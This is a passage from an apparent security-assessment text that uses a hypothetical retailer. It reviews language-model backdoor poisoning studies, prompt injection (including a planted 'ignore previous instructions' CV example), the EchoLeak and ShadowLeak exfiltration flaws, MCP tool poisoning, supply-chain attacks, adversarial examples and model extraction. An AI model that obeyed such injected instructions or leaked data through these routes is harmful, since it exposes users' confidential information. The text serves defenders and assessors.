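A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The backdoor survived the clean training, more strongly in the larger models. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, it worked on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger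 was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the chance on a single attempt is lower.

These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker would have planted about half a million. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 short documents contained roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones in the earlier study. It would therefore be wrong to tell the retailer that 250 documents can make an assistant pay out refunds. Because every run used the same amount of training data, the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data caused the decline.

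For at least one kind of poisoning, success depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so doubling the count at the same percentage didn't help the attacker. This fits the explanation that clean text counteracts poisoning, since a general preference isn't tied to a rare trigger and every clean example pulls the model back towards normal. An assessor who doesn't know which attack to expect should therefore record both how many items an outsider could add and what fraction of the set they would form.

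### How well filtering and provenance records hold up

Filtering means searching the data for suspicious items and removing them before training. Anthropic argues that the defender has an advantage here, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then take time to examine them.

The advantage depends on recognising the documents. Draganov and colleagues first tested their filters on a standard backdoor from earlier research, triggered by an odd word, and the filters caught every poisoned example. For their own attack, they told a language model to admire a chosen subject and answer ordinary questions briefly, then deleted every answer that hinted at the subject. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, the model answered a request to explain an API with "A software intermediary." Models trained on thousands of such answers still picked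 up the preference.

None of the main filters found more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged clean data about as often. One of these filters was a language model that the team had told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted. Rewording every answer with another model had uneven effects. Compared with removing a random tenth of the data, it reduced the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan as its favourite from 78% to 24%, but raised the share for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%. Questioning the trained models directly worked better. A judging model reported a problem in every test on models that showed the preference without a trigger, but it also did so in 30% of the tests on a clean model, and it did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

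In most of the experiments on this attack, every example in the training set was poisoned, so the attacker would have to supply the whole set, as a dishonest data vendor could. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning. Getting a model to express fondness for Reagan is also very different from getting it to issue a fraudulent refund.

A filter that removes most poisoned documents may still leave enough for an attack to succeed. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain. The filter would have to remove 96% to leave only 100. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument about near-perfect filters, and add that their poisoned documents read as ordinary technical prose. In their tests, such prose worked far better than imitation chat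 transcripts, which would have been easier to spot.

Provenance records let a developer trace training data, which a filter that only checks whether items look bad can't do. They show where each item came from, when it was collected, who could have edited it, and a fingerprint of its contents. For example, a retailer that trains models on forum posts could record the account behind each post and exclude accounts less than a month old. If it later discovers a planted answer, it can find everything else from that account and every model trained on those posts.

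Hu and colleagues and Draganov and colleagues both recommend keeping provenance records, but neither team measured how much poisoning this prevents. Even a complete and accurate record can't rule out poisoning, because the vendor it identifies may have poisoned the data deliberately. Keeping the records still seems worthwhile for the retailer, mainly because they are cheap to keep for a forum it runs itself and because they make recovery possible. Neither the records nor the filters justify letting a model spend money unsupervised.

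### Training data that leaks out

A model can also leak its training data. Language models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them to a user who finds the right prompt, and some attacks can work out from a model's answers alone whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Anyone who can query the model can try these attacks. The weakness usually comes from an earlier decision to train on records that the model didn't need.

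If the retailer retrained its assistant on old emails, customers' addresses could end up in the model's parameters, and deleting the emails would not remove the addresses. It is safer to strip out names and addresses before training and to delete duplicates, because a model memorises repeated passages more readily. Some training methods also limit how much any single record can influence the model, though they generally reduce accuracy somewhat. If the assistant instead looks up addresses in a database when it needs them, the retailer can control access to each record and delete it when a customer asks.

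### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Looking things up creates a different weakness, because whatever the assistant looks up becomes part of its input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. The recruiter's software sends the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. One applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The applicant has no access to the system, but the recruiter's software passes the hidden sentence to the model with the rest of the CV.

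The applicant's sentence works because the software passes the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents to the model as a single stream of tokens. The model predicts what comes next from the whole stream, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between text to obey and text to read. The developer can write "the following is only a document" above the CV, but that label is more text in the same stream, and the applicant's sentence can still outweigh it.

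David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a database command into a form on a website. Programmers solved this by sending their own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely.

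The planted text can come from anything the model reads. Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and the results that tools return, and says that images, audio and video can also carry instructions as models become able to process them. In the retailer's system, a photograph of a damaged parcel could therefore carry an instruction, as could the email it came with. An attacker can hide the text from people by writing it in white on a white background.

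### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and company files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal confidential information by sending an employee one email. They reported it privately, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, and in June it received a public catalogue number, CVE-2025-32711.

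In the *EchoLeak* attack described by Reddy and Gujral (2025), the attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal files and puts confidential details into an image address in its answer. The employee's program sends these details to the attacker when it tries to load the image. The employee never has to open the email or click on anything.

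This required several weaknesses, in different components:

| Weakness | Component | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot put an outsider's email into the same input as confidential files | Data | Keep outside mail apart from internal documents |
| The detector for planted instructions missed text that seemed to address a human reader | Software | Improve the detector, which will still miss some |
| The filter on Copilot's answers removed links written in one format but not in another | Software | Block every unapproved address, whatever the format |
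| The employee's program loaded images automatically | Software | Stop automatic loading |
| The list of approved addresses included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside pages on request | Communications | Stop that service from forwarding such requests |

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the flaw's official title as "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which describes the harm but none of these weaknesses. The table omits Copilot's access to the employee's files because that access resembles Johnston's road near the facility. Copilot would be pointless without it, and it became dangerous only when combined with a stranger's email and a way out for the data.

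Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its type. Their claim rests on the target being a product in everyday use and the victim not having to click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which a planted email made Copilot gather information from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the employee clicked the link. The discoverers of both flaws did not set out to steal from anyone, and Microsoft knew of no customer who had been harmed by EchoLeak. The case proves that the attack was possible, but it is not evidence of how often criminals try it.

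*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research tool connected to a user's Gmail account, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that attack, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's own security software might not have recorded anything, and turning off automatic image loading on the user's computer would not have prevented the theft. Both attacks required an email from a stranger, access to private data and a way to send that data out.

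### Limiting what the model may do while it reads

Microsoft divides its defences into *probabilistic* ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Probabilistic defences include marking untrusted text, for example by inserting a special character between all its words, and running a classifier that looks for planted instructions. Deterministic defences include restricting which files the assistant can open and blocking known routes for data to leak out. Microsoft relies on human approval for some remaining risks, so Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

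The company's article gives no success rates for any of these, so it is hard to tell how much safety the marking and the classifier provide. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and considers lists of forbidden phrases especially weak because an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction. Microsoft itself advises developers to assume that injection will happen and to design the system to contain it.

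A guarantee also depends on what the rule behind it covers. Copilot's link filter was a fixed rule that covered one way of writing a link, and EchoLeak used another. The more dependable rules restrict what the model can do, whatever words the attacker uses. David C recommends one from an online discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This is more flexible than nccdavid's advice to treat every model as a potential attacker, because the same model can have broad access while it reads a manager's request and very little while it reads a stranger's email. David C offers the rule as a design principle, without measurements, but the reasoning is sound. If the assistant has no refund tool while it reads a fraudster's email, no wording in the email can make it issue a refund.

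The rule is somewhat inconvenient, since a genuine customer who asks for a refund by email would have to log in first or wait for an employee. It is also easy to apply incompletely. Suppose the assistant summarises each email and saves the summary in the customer's record. The next day it reads the record with full privileges, as the retailer's own data, and treats any instruction left in the summary as coming from a trusted source. To prevent this, the program has to store the original email's author with the summary and apply a stranger's privileges whenever the assistant reads it.

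## Vulnerabilities in software and in the model

An attacker who can't fool the assistant can try to change the program around it. Suppose the retailer follows David C's rule and takes away the refund tool whenever the assistant reads a stranger's email. An intruder who controls the server can put the tool back. Most of the software on that server came from outside the company, including the libraries, the tool the engineers used to build the agent, the model file and the *inference server*, which is the program that holds the model and answers requests to it.

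Weaknesses in a trained model need different repairs from weaknesses in ordinary code. A programmer can find the line that skips a check and rewrite it, but a model has no faulty line to find, because nobody wrote its parameters and there may be billions of them. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, point out that defenders can essentially detect an attack on such a model only from its wrong behaviour, which may be hard to notice.

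### Model files that run code

Suppose an engineer at the retailer downloads an email classifier from a public site. If the file is in *pickle* format, a common way to save Python objects, it contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them as it loads the file. Some of these instructions call a function by name, because certain objects can't be rebuilt without one, and Python doesn't check that the function has anything to do with a model. An attacker can therefore name a function that runs a command on the engineer's computer. The command runs while the file loads, before she has tested the classifier, and it can read whatever she can read.

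The malicious models that appeared on Hugging Face in early 2024 exploited this weakness. Developers have since added protections, but Smith and Ingram report that models exploiting the same weakness were still on the site in early 2025. They blame a shortage of alternative formats and a community that cares more about performance than security. The second reason seems stronger, since at least one alternative, safetensors, is already widely used.

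A format of that kind stores only the numbers, their names and the shape of each table. The loading program copies them into memory. The file has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. The code that describes the model's structure must come from elsewhere, normally a library the engineer already uses. An attacker could still do damage with a malformed file, but would first have to find a bug in the loading program, whereas pickle calls functions by design.

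Support for old file formats can undo newer protections. Keras, a library for building models, lets developers add their own small functions, which it saved as runnable code. Later versions address this risk with a safe mode. To stay compatible with older files, however, Keras still loads the vulnerable code when a file comes from version 2.12 or earlier, so an attacker can supply an old file. An assessor who correctly notes that Keras is up to date could therefore still miss that the loader accepts old files.

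A safe file format protects the computer that loads the model, but the model's parameters may still contain a backdoor. Engineers often reduce the precision of these parameters, for example from 32 bits to 8, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which this conversion activates a backdoor, so a model that passes every test at full precision misbehaves after it is converted. The retailer should test the version it will actually run, and first open any unfamiliar model on a machine that holds nothing of value.

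### Packages under a trusted name

The engineer's classifier also needs libraries, and an attacker can sometimes supply one. In late 2022 the developers of PyTorch, another library for building models, kept test versions of their packages, including one called torchtriton, in their own index. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python. The standard installer gave PyPI priority when both indexes had a package with that name, so the attacker didn't have to break into PyTorch's index to get the malicious version installed. According to Smith and Ingram, it collected usernames, files from the user's home directory and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords.

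In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many companies run on their own software. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), they published a malicious release and redirected existing version labels to code that steals passwords. A company could therefore receive the malware even if it requested the same version as always. The theft probably led to a second compromise, of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to models from many companies. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors. That figure measures how far the damage could have spread, not how many companies installed an altered package.

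The retailer can defend itself by recording a fingerprint of each package it approves and refusing any package that doesn't match. This would have stopped both the moved labels and the fake torchtriton package. But it would also stop urgent repairs from arriving automatically, and attackers now exploit some flaws within a day of their announcement, so the retailer also needs someone who can approve repairs quickly.

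An assessment also needs to identify the software a system runs. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary vulnerability scanners miss much AI software because it is too new to be in their databases. Version numbers also cause trouble, because a scanner designed for numbers such as 1.3.0 can't easily determine whether build "b7824" of llama.cpp, a popular inference server, predates or follows a fix. Yang and colleagues work at Tencent and built a scanner to fill this gap, so they have a stake in the argument, but an assessor can check it by running an ordinary scanner on a machine whose software is already known.

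The weaknesses such a search finds are often simple. An inference server without a login lets strangers use expensive hardware and copy or alter the model. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) examined 854 machine learning repositories and found that the most frequent flaws were three that programmers knew about long before language models: denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

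### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Its server had a web address for validating Python code. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2025) reports that the server passed any code sent there to *exec()*, a Python function that runs text as a program. The server had no adequate login check and no sandbox to isolate the code from the rest of the machine.

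Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore take it over. The flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), rates it 9.8 out of 10 because the attack was easy and required neither an account nor any action by a user. The record appeared on 7 April 2025 and classifies the weakness as missing authentication. On 5 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives 26 May as the deadline to apply the available mitigations or stop using the product. The catalogue entry does not show how many victims there were.

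Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0. An owner who couldn't upgrade could restrict network access to the server instead. That would keep out most attackers, but someone already inside the network, such as an employee with a grudge, could still exploit the flaw.

The repair also left open a second address that led to the same *exec()* call, which the researcher Aviral Srivastava found by studying how the developers had fixed the flaw. This address ran public flows, the agents that Langflow users publish for anybody to try, so requiring a login would have broken the feature. The server should have run only the stored version of each flow, but it also accepted a replacement from the visitor, including any code in it. Srivastava's remedy was to stop accepting replacements. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of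 Disclosure* (2026), the first attacks came within 20 hours of the public advisory of 17 March 2026. Nobody had published a working exploit, so the attackers built their own from the advisory's description.

Johnston prefers specific findings, but the first Langflow flaw shows that a finding can be too specific. Describing the flaw as "the validation address has no login check" leads developers to repair only that address, whereas "the server runs code that visitors send" would have led them to look for every route to *exec()*.

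| Flaw | What was missing | Who could reach it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A login check and a sandbox for submitted code | Anyone who could connect | Version 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A rule that public flows run only stored code | Anyone who could connect | Stop accepting visitors' definitions |
| CVE-2026-55255 | A check that the user owns the flow | Anyone with an account | Version 1.9.2 |
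| CVE-2026-33497 | A limit on which files a request for a profile picture can read | Anyone who could connect | Version 1.7.1 and a new signing key |

The third flaw is the same mistake as the one in the retailer's refund tool, which never checks that an order belongs to the sender. A logged-in user could run somebody else's flow by supplying its identification number. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes one intruder who ran other people's flows with an added instruction to reveal the passwords stored in them. This flaw gave the intruder nothing beyond what the second flaw did on a server with a single owner, but on a server shared by many companies it let one customer use another's passwords, which the code-running flaw could not do by itself.

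The fourth flaw let an attacker read the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Upgrading doesn't invalidate a stolen key, so the owner has to replace it after upgrading. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 internet addresses that sent matching requests in the second half of August 2026, although these attempts may not have succeeded. By then CISA's catalogue contained six other Langflow flaws. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that let strangers run code without logging in.

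### How tiny changes add up

Even if the code around the model is correct, an attacker can still cause the model to make mistakes he chooses. Suppose the retailer uses a second classifier to judge whether customers' photographs show a damaged parcel. It shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 input values. A customer with an undamaged parcel wants the classifier to judge it damaged.

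Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why changes too small to notice might be enough. They began with the simplest case, a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value x by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "damaged". The attacker may change each value by no more than a small amount e. To raise the score as far as possible, he adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Each change then pushes the score up by e times the size of that weight, and none of them cancel:

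change in score = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

Here m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. If m is 0.001 and the attacker shifts every value by 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white, the score changes by 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, which is about 1.5. A photograph that scored −1 now scores +0.5. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the classifier's confidence that the parcel is damaged rises from 27% to 62%.

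Random changes of the same size would hardly matter, because some would raise the score and others lower it. If every weight has size 0.001, the effects compare as follows:

| Number of inputs | Change when every shift helps the attacker | Typical change when the shifts are random |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (a small picture of a handwritten digit) | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| 150,528 (the parcel photograph) | 1.5 | 0.004 |

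The effect of the deliberate change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of the random one grows only with the square root of that number. Ordinary testing with slightly noisy photographs would therefore lead the retailer to overestimate the model's security.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The attacker uses the *gradient* instead of the weights. The gradient measures how much the model's error would rise if each input value rose slightly. In the fast gradient sign method, as they called it, the attacker shifts every value by e in the direction that increases the error. When they shifted the values by 0.25 in pictures of handwritten digits, people could still read the digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%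 in those wrong answers.

The fraudster cannot change an email by 1%, but he can get a similar effect by adding many words that a classifier treats as slight evidence that an email is legitimate. Attackers have long used such "good words" against spam filters. Raff, Benaroch and Farris describe the same trick against the antivirus product Cylance in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Cylance let malicious files through when they contained text it associated with harmless programs.

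### Disputes about the cause

Later work has weakened the linear explanation for neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's main assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the small region around an input, and found that the networks in the experiment did not. They were even less linear in the direction of the fast gradient attack than in random directions. The sum above remains correct for a linear model, and the attack works on many neural networks, but the sum may not explain why.

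*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes in its review of the competing theories that linear models don't always have adversarial examples either. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), they do when the input is nearer to the point where the classifier changes its answer than to the point where the correct answer changes. The parcel photograph meets this condition, because a 1% change in brightness changes the classifier's answer but doesn't damage the parcel.

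Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) offered a geometric explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. For one artificial dataset with many dimensions, they proved that any model's error rate limits the average distance from an input to the nearest input it misclassifies. Even if the model rarely makes errors, most inputs are close to one it gets wrong. The proof doesn't carry over directly to real photographs, which are less regular than that dataset.

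Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse, and models learn them because they improve accuracy. Berghoff and colleagues note that this would also explain why an attack on one model often works on another, since both would have learned the same patterns. The retailer's classifier would be harder to fool if it ignored these patterns, but it would also be less accurate on unaltered photographs.

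### The price of a robust model

The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, the error rate on their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or more. But they had used the same quick attack for training and testing, and stronger attacks soon followed. Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no general defence could reliably withstand an attacker who knew how it worked.

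Raff and colleagues still described a "lack of success" in building robust models in 2025. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They calculated when that loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Suppose the normal model is right on a share A of ordinary inputs and fails on every attack, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. If attacks make up a share p of the inputs and all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. For a normal model that is 95% accurate and faces 1% attacks, the limit is 0.95 of a percentage point, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

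This leaves out the cost of training and assumes that a successful fraud costs no more than an honest mistake. That assumption matters a lot, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a fraud costs the retailer 20 times as much, then by the same reasoning the robust model can be about 16 points less accurate and still be worth using. The retailer can estimate p by having an employee check a random sample of the classifier's decisions, which would be useful whatever it decided about robustness.

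Newer attacks don't need gradients. Foundjem and colleagues describe text-only methods that use a language model's own comparisons between possible inputs to improve an attack step by step. They report that larger models can be more vulnerable to these methods. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed adversarial inputs among the incidents that lack clear methods of detection or repair. The retailer should therefore assume that somebody can fool the parcel classifier, and require more than a photograph before it pays out for an expensive item.

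### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers may still be able to build a copy. *Model extraction* works roughly like this:

1. The attacker collects inputs of the kind the model normally receives.
2. He sends them to the model and records each answer.
3. He trains a substitute model to give the same answers.
4. He sends more inputs, particularly ones on which the substitute is unsure, and trains it again.

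The owner creates the weakness by answering unlimited queries in detail. A linear classifier that reports its exact score is an extreme case. An attacker can submit an input of all zeros to learn any fixed number that the classifier adds to every score, then set one value at a time to 1, leaving the rest at zero, to work out each weight. With 150,528 input values, the attacker would have an exact copy after 150,529 queries. If the classifier answered only "damaged" or "undamaged", the attacker would need far more queries, because each would reveal at most one yes or no. Neural networks are harder to copy exactly, but exact scores help an attacker to copy them too.

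With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, making the exact copy would take about five months, or two weeks for somebody with ten accounts. The retailer should combine such a limit with shorter answers. It can also look for customers who behave oddly. Raff and colleagues suggest that a translation service should be suspicious of a user who appears to live in France but queries many pairs of languages, none of which include French.

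They consider model theft "solvable" and, for most companies, an unlikely threat. A thief copying a translation service with more than 100 languages would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times, so building his own service would be no harder. This reasoning makes sense for a competitor, but a fraudster may want only a rough copy of the parcel classifier, to practise on before he submits a photograph. Microsoft's red team practised in this way on its copy of the company's cloud-request model.

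The retailer can make extraction much harder by not returning an answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call a model "invisible" if its users can't observe what it decides. Facebook's spam detection combines several layers of models and ordinary rules, and responds with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer caught him. The retailer's email classifier could be nearly invisible, since the sender never needs to know that it marked his message suspicious, but the assistant has to show users its answers.

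### Is ordinary hacking more practical?

Smith and Ingram claim that, "assuming cyber access", intrusion is often more practical than a mathematical attack, but the paper they cite, by Apruzzese and colleagues, supports only part of that claim.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident caused by an adversarial example. They also studied a 2021 competition in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers who measure an attacker's effort in queries would miss the time the winners spent thinking. Apruzzese and colleagues do not settle whether real attackers compute gradients,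 concluding that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

This is decent evidence that attackers seldom need advanced mathematics, but not that they prefer to break in. The competitors changed only their own web pages, and so did the real phishers who got past a commercial detector with cropped and blurred images. Simple evasion from outside is a third option, and probably the most practical one for the retailer's fraudster, who has an email account and a few hours.

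The phrase "assuming cyber access" also leaves out what may be the hardest part of the attack, gaining that access. An attacker who can already write to the server can replace the classifier outright and doesn't need a mathematical attack. Gaining write access took a single request on an exposed Langflow server, but it could take months on a well-run one.

The incidents themselves support the claim better. Attackers have exploited Langflow and planted malicious models and packages. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. The collection is small, and these records probably over-represent ordinary hacking, because an intrusion can leave evidence such as logs or a missing password, while a successful adversarial photograph looks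 like one more classifier error. Little new evidence has appeared since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete sign of real intruders using gradients to evade detection, but its source is again Apruzzese.

For the retailer, the time each check takes is a better guide to what to check first than the incident counts are. In an afternoon, an assessor can find out whether strangers can reach the server and whether anything on it runs code without a login. Rewording some fraudulent emails by hand to see which ones get through would take another afternoon. Testing the parcel classifier against gradient attacks can wait, unless the retailer puts the classifier in its phone app, where any customer could extract the model and study it.

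## Vulnerabilities in communications

A phone app would put the parcel classifier in strangers' hands, and it would also have to exchange messages with the retailer's servers over Wi-Fi and mobile networks that the retailer doesn't run. Flawless code at both ends would not by itself protect those messages in transit. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) groups interception, message injection, impersonation and altered tool calls under a single attacker objective, "communication compromise". To find the weaknesses behind these threats, the assessor can ask who can read or alter the messages on each channel, and how each end verifies the other's identity.

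Suppose the retailer has grown, and now has a separate agent for refunds, cameras in its warehouse and a small delivery robot.

| Channel | Who can read it | Who can alter it | How each end knows the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to model: a customer uses the website chat | Both ends; the Wi-Fi owner too, if the connection is unencrypted | The same people | The website shows a certificate, and the customer logs in |
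| Model to tools: the assistant asks the courier where a parcel is | The courier, and any program that relays the request | The courier, or whoever takes over its server | A certificate one way and a password or token the other, sometimes nothing |
| Agent to agent: the assistant asks the refund agent to pay | Anyone with access to the shared message queue | Any program that can write to the queue | Often just a name in the message |
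| Sensor to model: a camera sends video to the parcel classifier | Anyone on the warehouse network, if the video is unencrypted | The same people, or someone who swaps the camera | Often just the camera's network address |
| Device to cloud: the robot reports its position and receives orders | Anyone in radio range, if the link is unencrypted | A forger, if nothing authenticates the orders; a jammer can block them | A secret key stored in the robot |

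Most of these channels can use TLS, the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS hides the content, reveals tampering in transit and lets the client check the server's name against a certificate. The certificate shows that the server belongs to the courier, but the courier may still be dishonest or have an intruder on its server.

### How a model finds and calls a tool

The assistant could reach the courier through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million a month, though automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so that isn't a count of users. A tool call goes like this:

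1. The application that runs the model connects to an MCP *server*, a program that offers tools. The server may run on the same computer or somewhere on the internet.
2. The application asks which tools the server has. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts.
3. The application adds this list to the model's input.
4. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, such as a parcel number. The application sends them to the server.
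5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the application also adds to the model's input.

Text written by the server's owner therefore reaches the model twice. The description arrives in the third step, before the customer has asked for anything. The result in the fifth step can carry a prompt injection, like any other document.

### Instructions in a tool's description

The courier might describe its tool as returning a parcel's location. A dishonest courier could add an instruction for the model to first send it the customer's full address and not mention doing so. Yang and colleagues point out that the model reads descriptions as trusted context, and call this attack *tool poisoning*. The attack may work even if the model never calls the poisoned tool, because the tool's description could also change how the model uses the refund tool.

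The assessor classifies the text of a description as data. The application may accept a new description from the server without telling anyone, which is a communications weakness. A server can operate safely until people trust it and then become malicious, which security researchers call a *rug pull*.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, looked for both problems in the public MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server. He scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in August 2026 and found no poisoned descriptions, which puts the likely rate below about one in 3,700. His scanner matched fixed text patterns, so it would miss a disguised instruction, and a remote server can send a description that differs from its published code. Still, crude poisoning seems rare enough that the retailer needn't make it the top priority.

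Changes were much more common. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host without changing their name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so nobody can look up earlier ones there.

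He recommends *pinning*, in which the application records the server's host and a fingerprint of its package at first use, and warns the user if either changes. The retailer could fingerprint the descriptions as well. But these checks produce many warnings. Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first appearing, and an employee who sees a warning every morning will probably start approving them unread. Pinning also can't detect a remote server that keeps its description but secretly changes what it does with the parcel numbers.

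### Connecting to the wrong server

The second weakness, which doesn't involve the model's reading, was in mcp-remote, a small program that connects applications designed for local MCP servers to remote ones. If a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), published by JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, explains that versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 didn't check the address the server sent. A hostile server could disguise a command as an address, and the user's computer would run it. On Windows, the attacker could run any command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had less control over them.

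An attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in two ways. They could run a malicious server, or hijack a legitimate one, and wait for a user to connect. They could also join the same local network as a user who connects without encryption, and respond in place of the legitimate server. Using HTTPS would stop the second attack but not the first, because the attacker would control the server at the other end of the encrypted connection.

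Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw, but the assessor should still record two weaknesses because the update repairs only how mcp-remote handles addresses. If any employee can still connect company software to any server on the internet, the next flaw of this kind will be just as easy to reach. A list of approved servers would help protect against undiscovered flaws.

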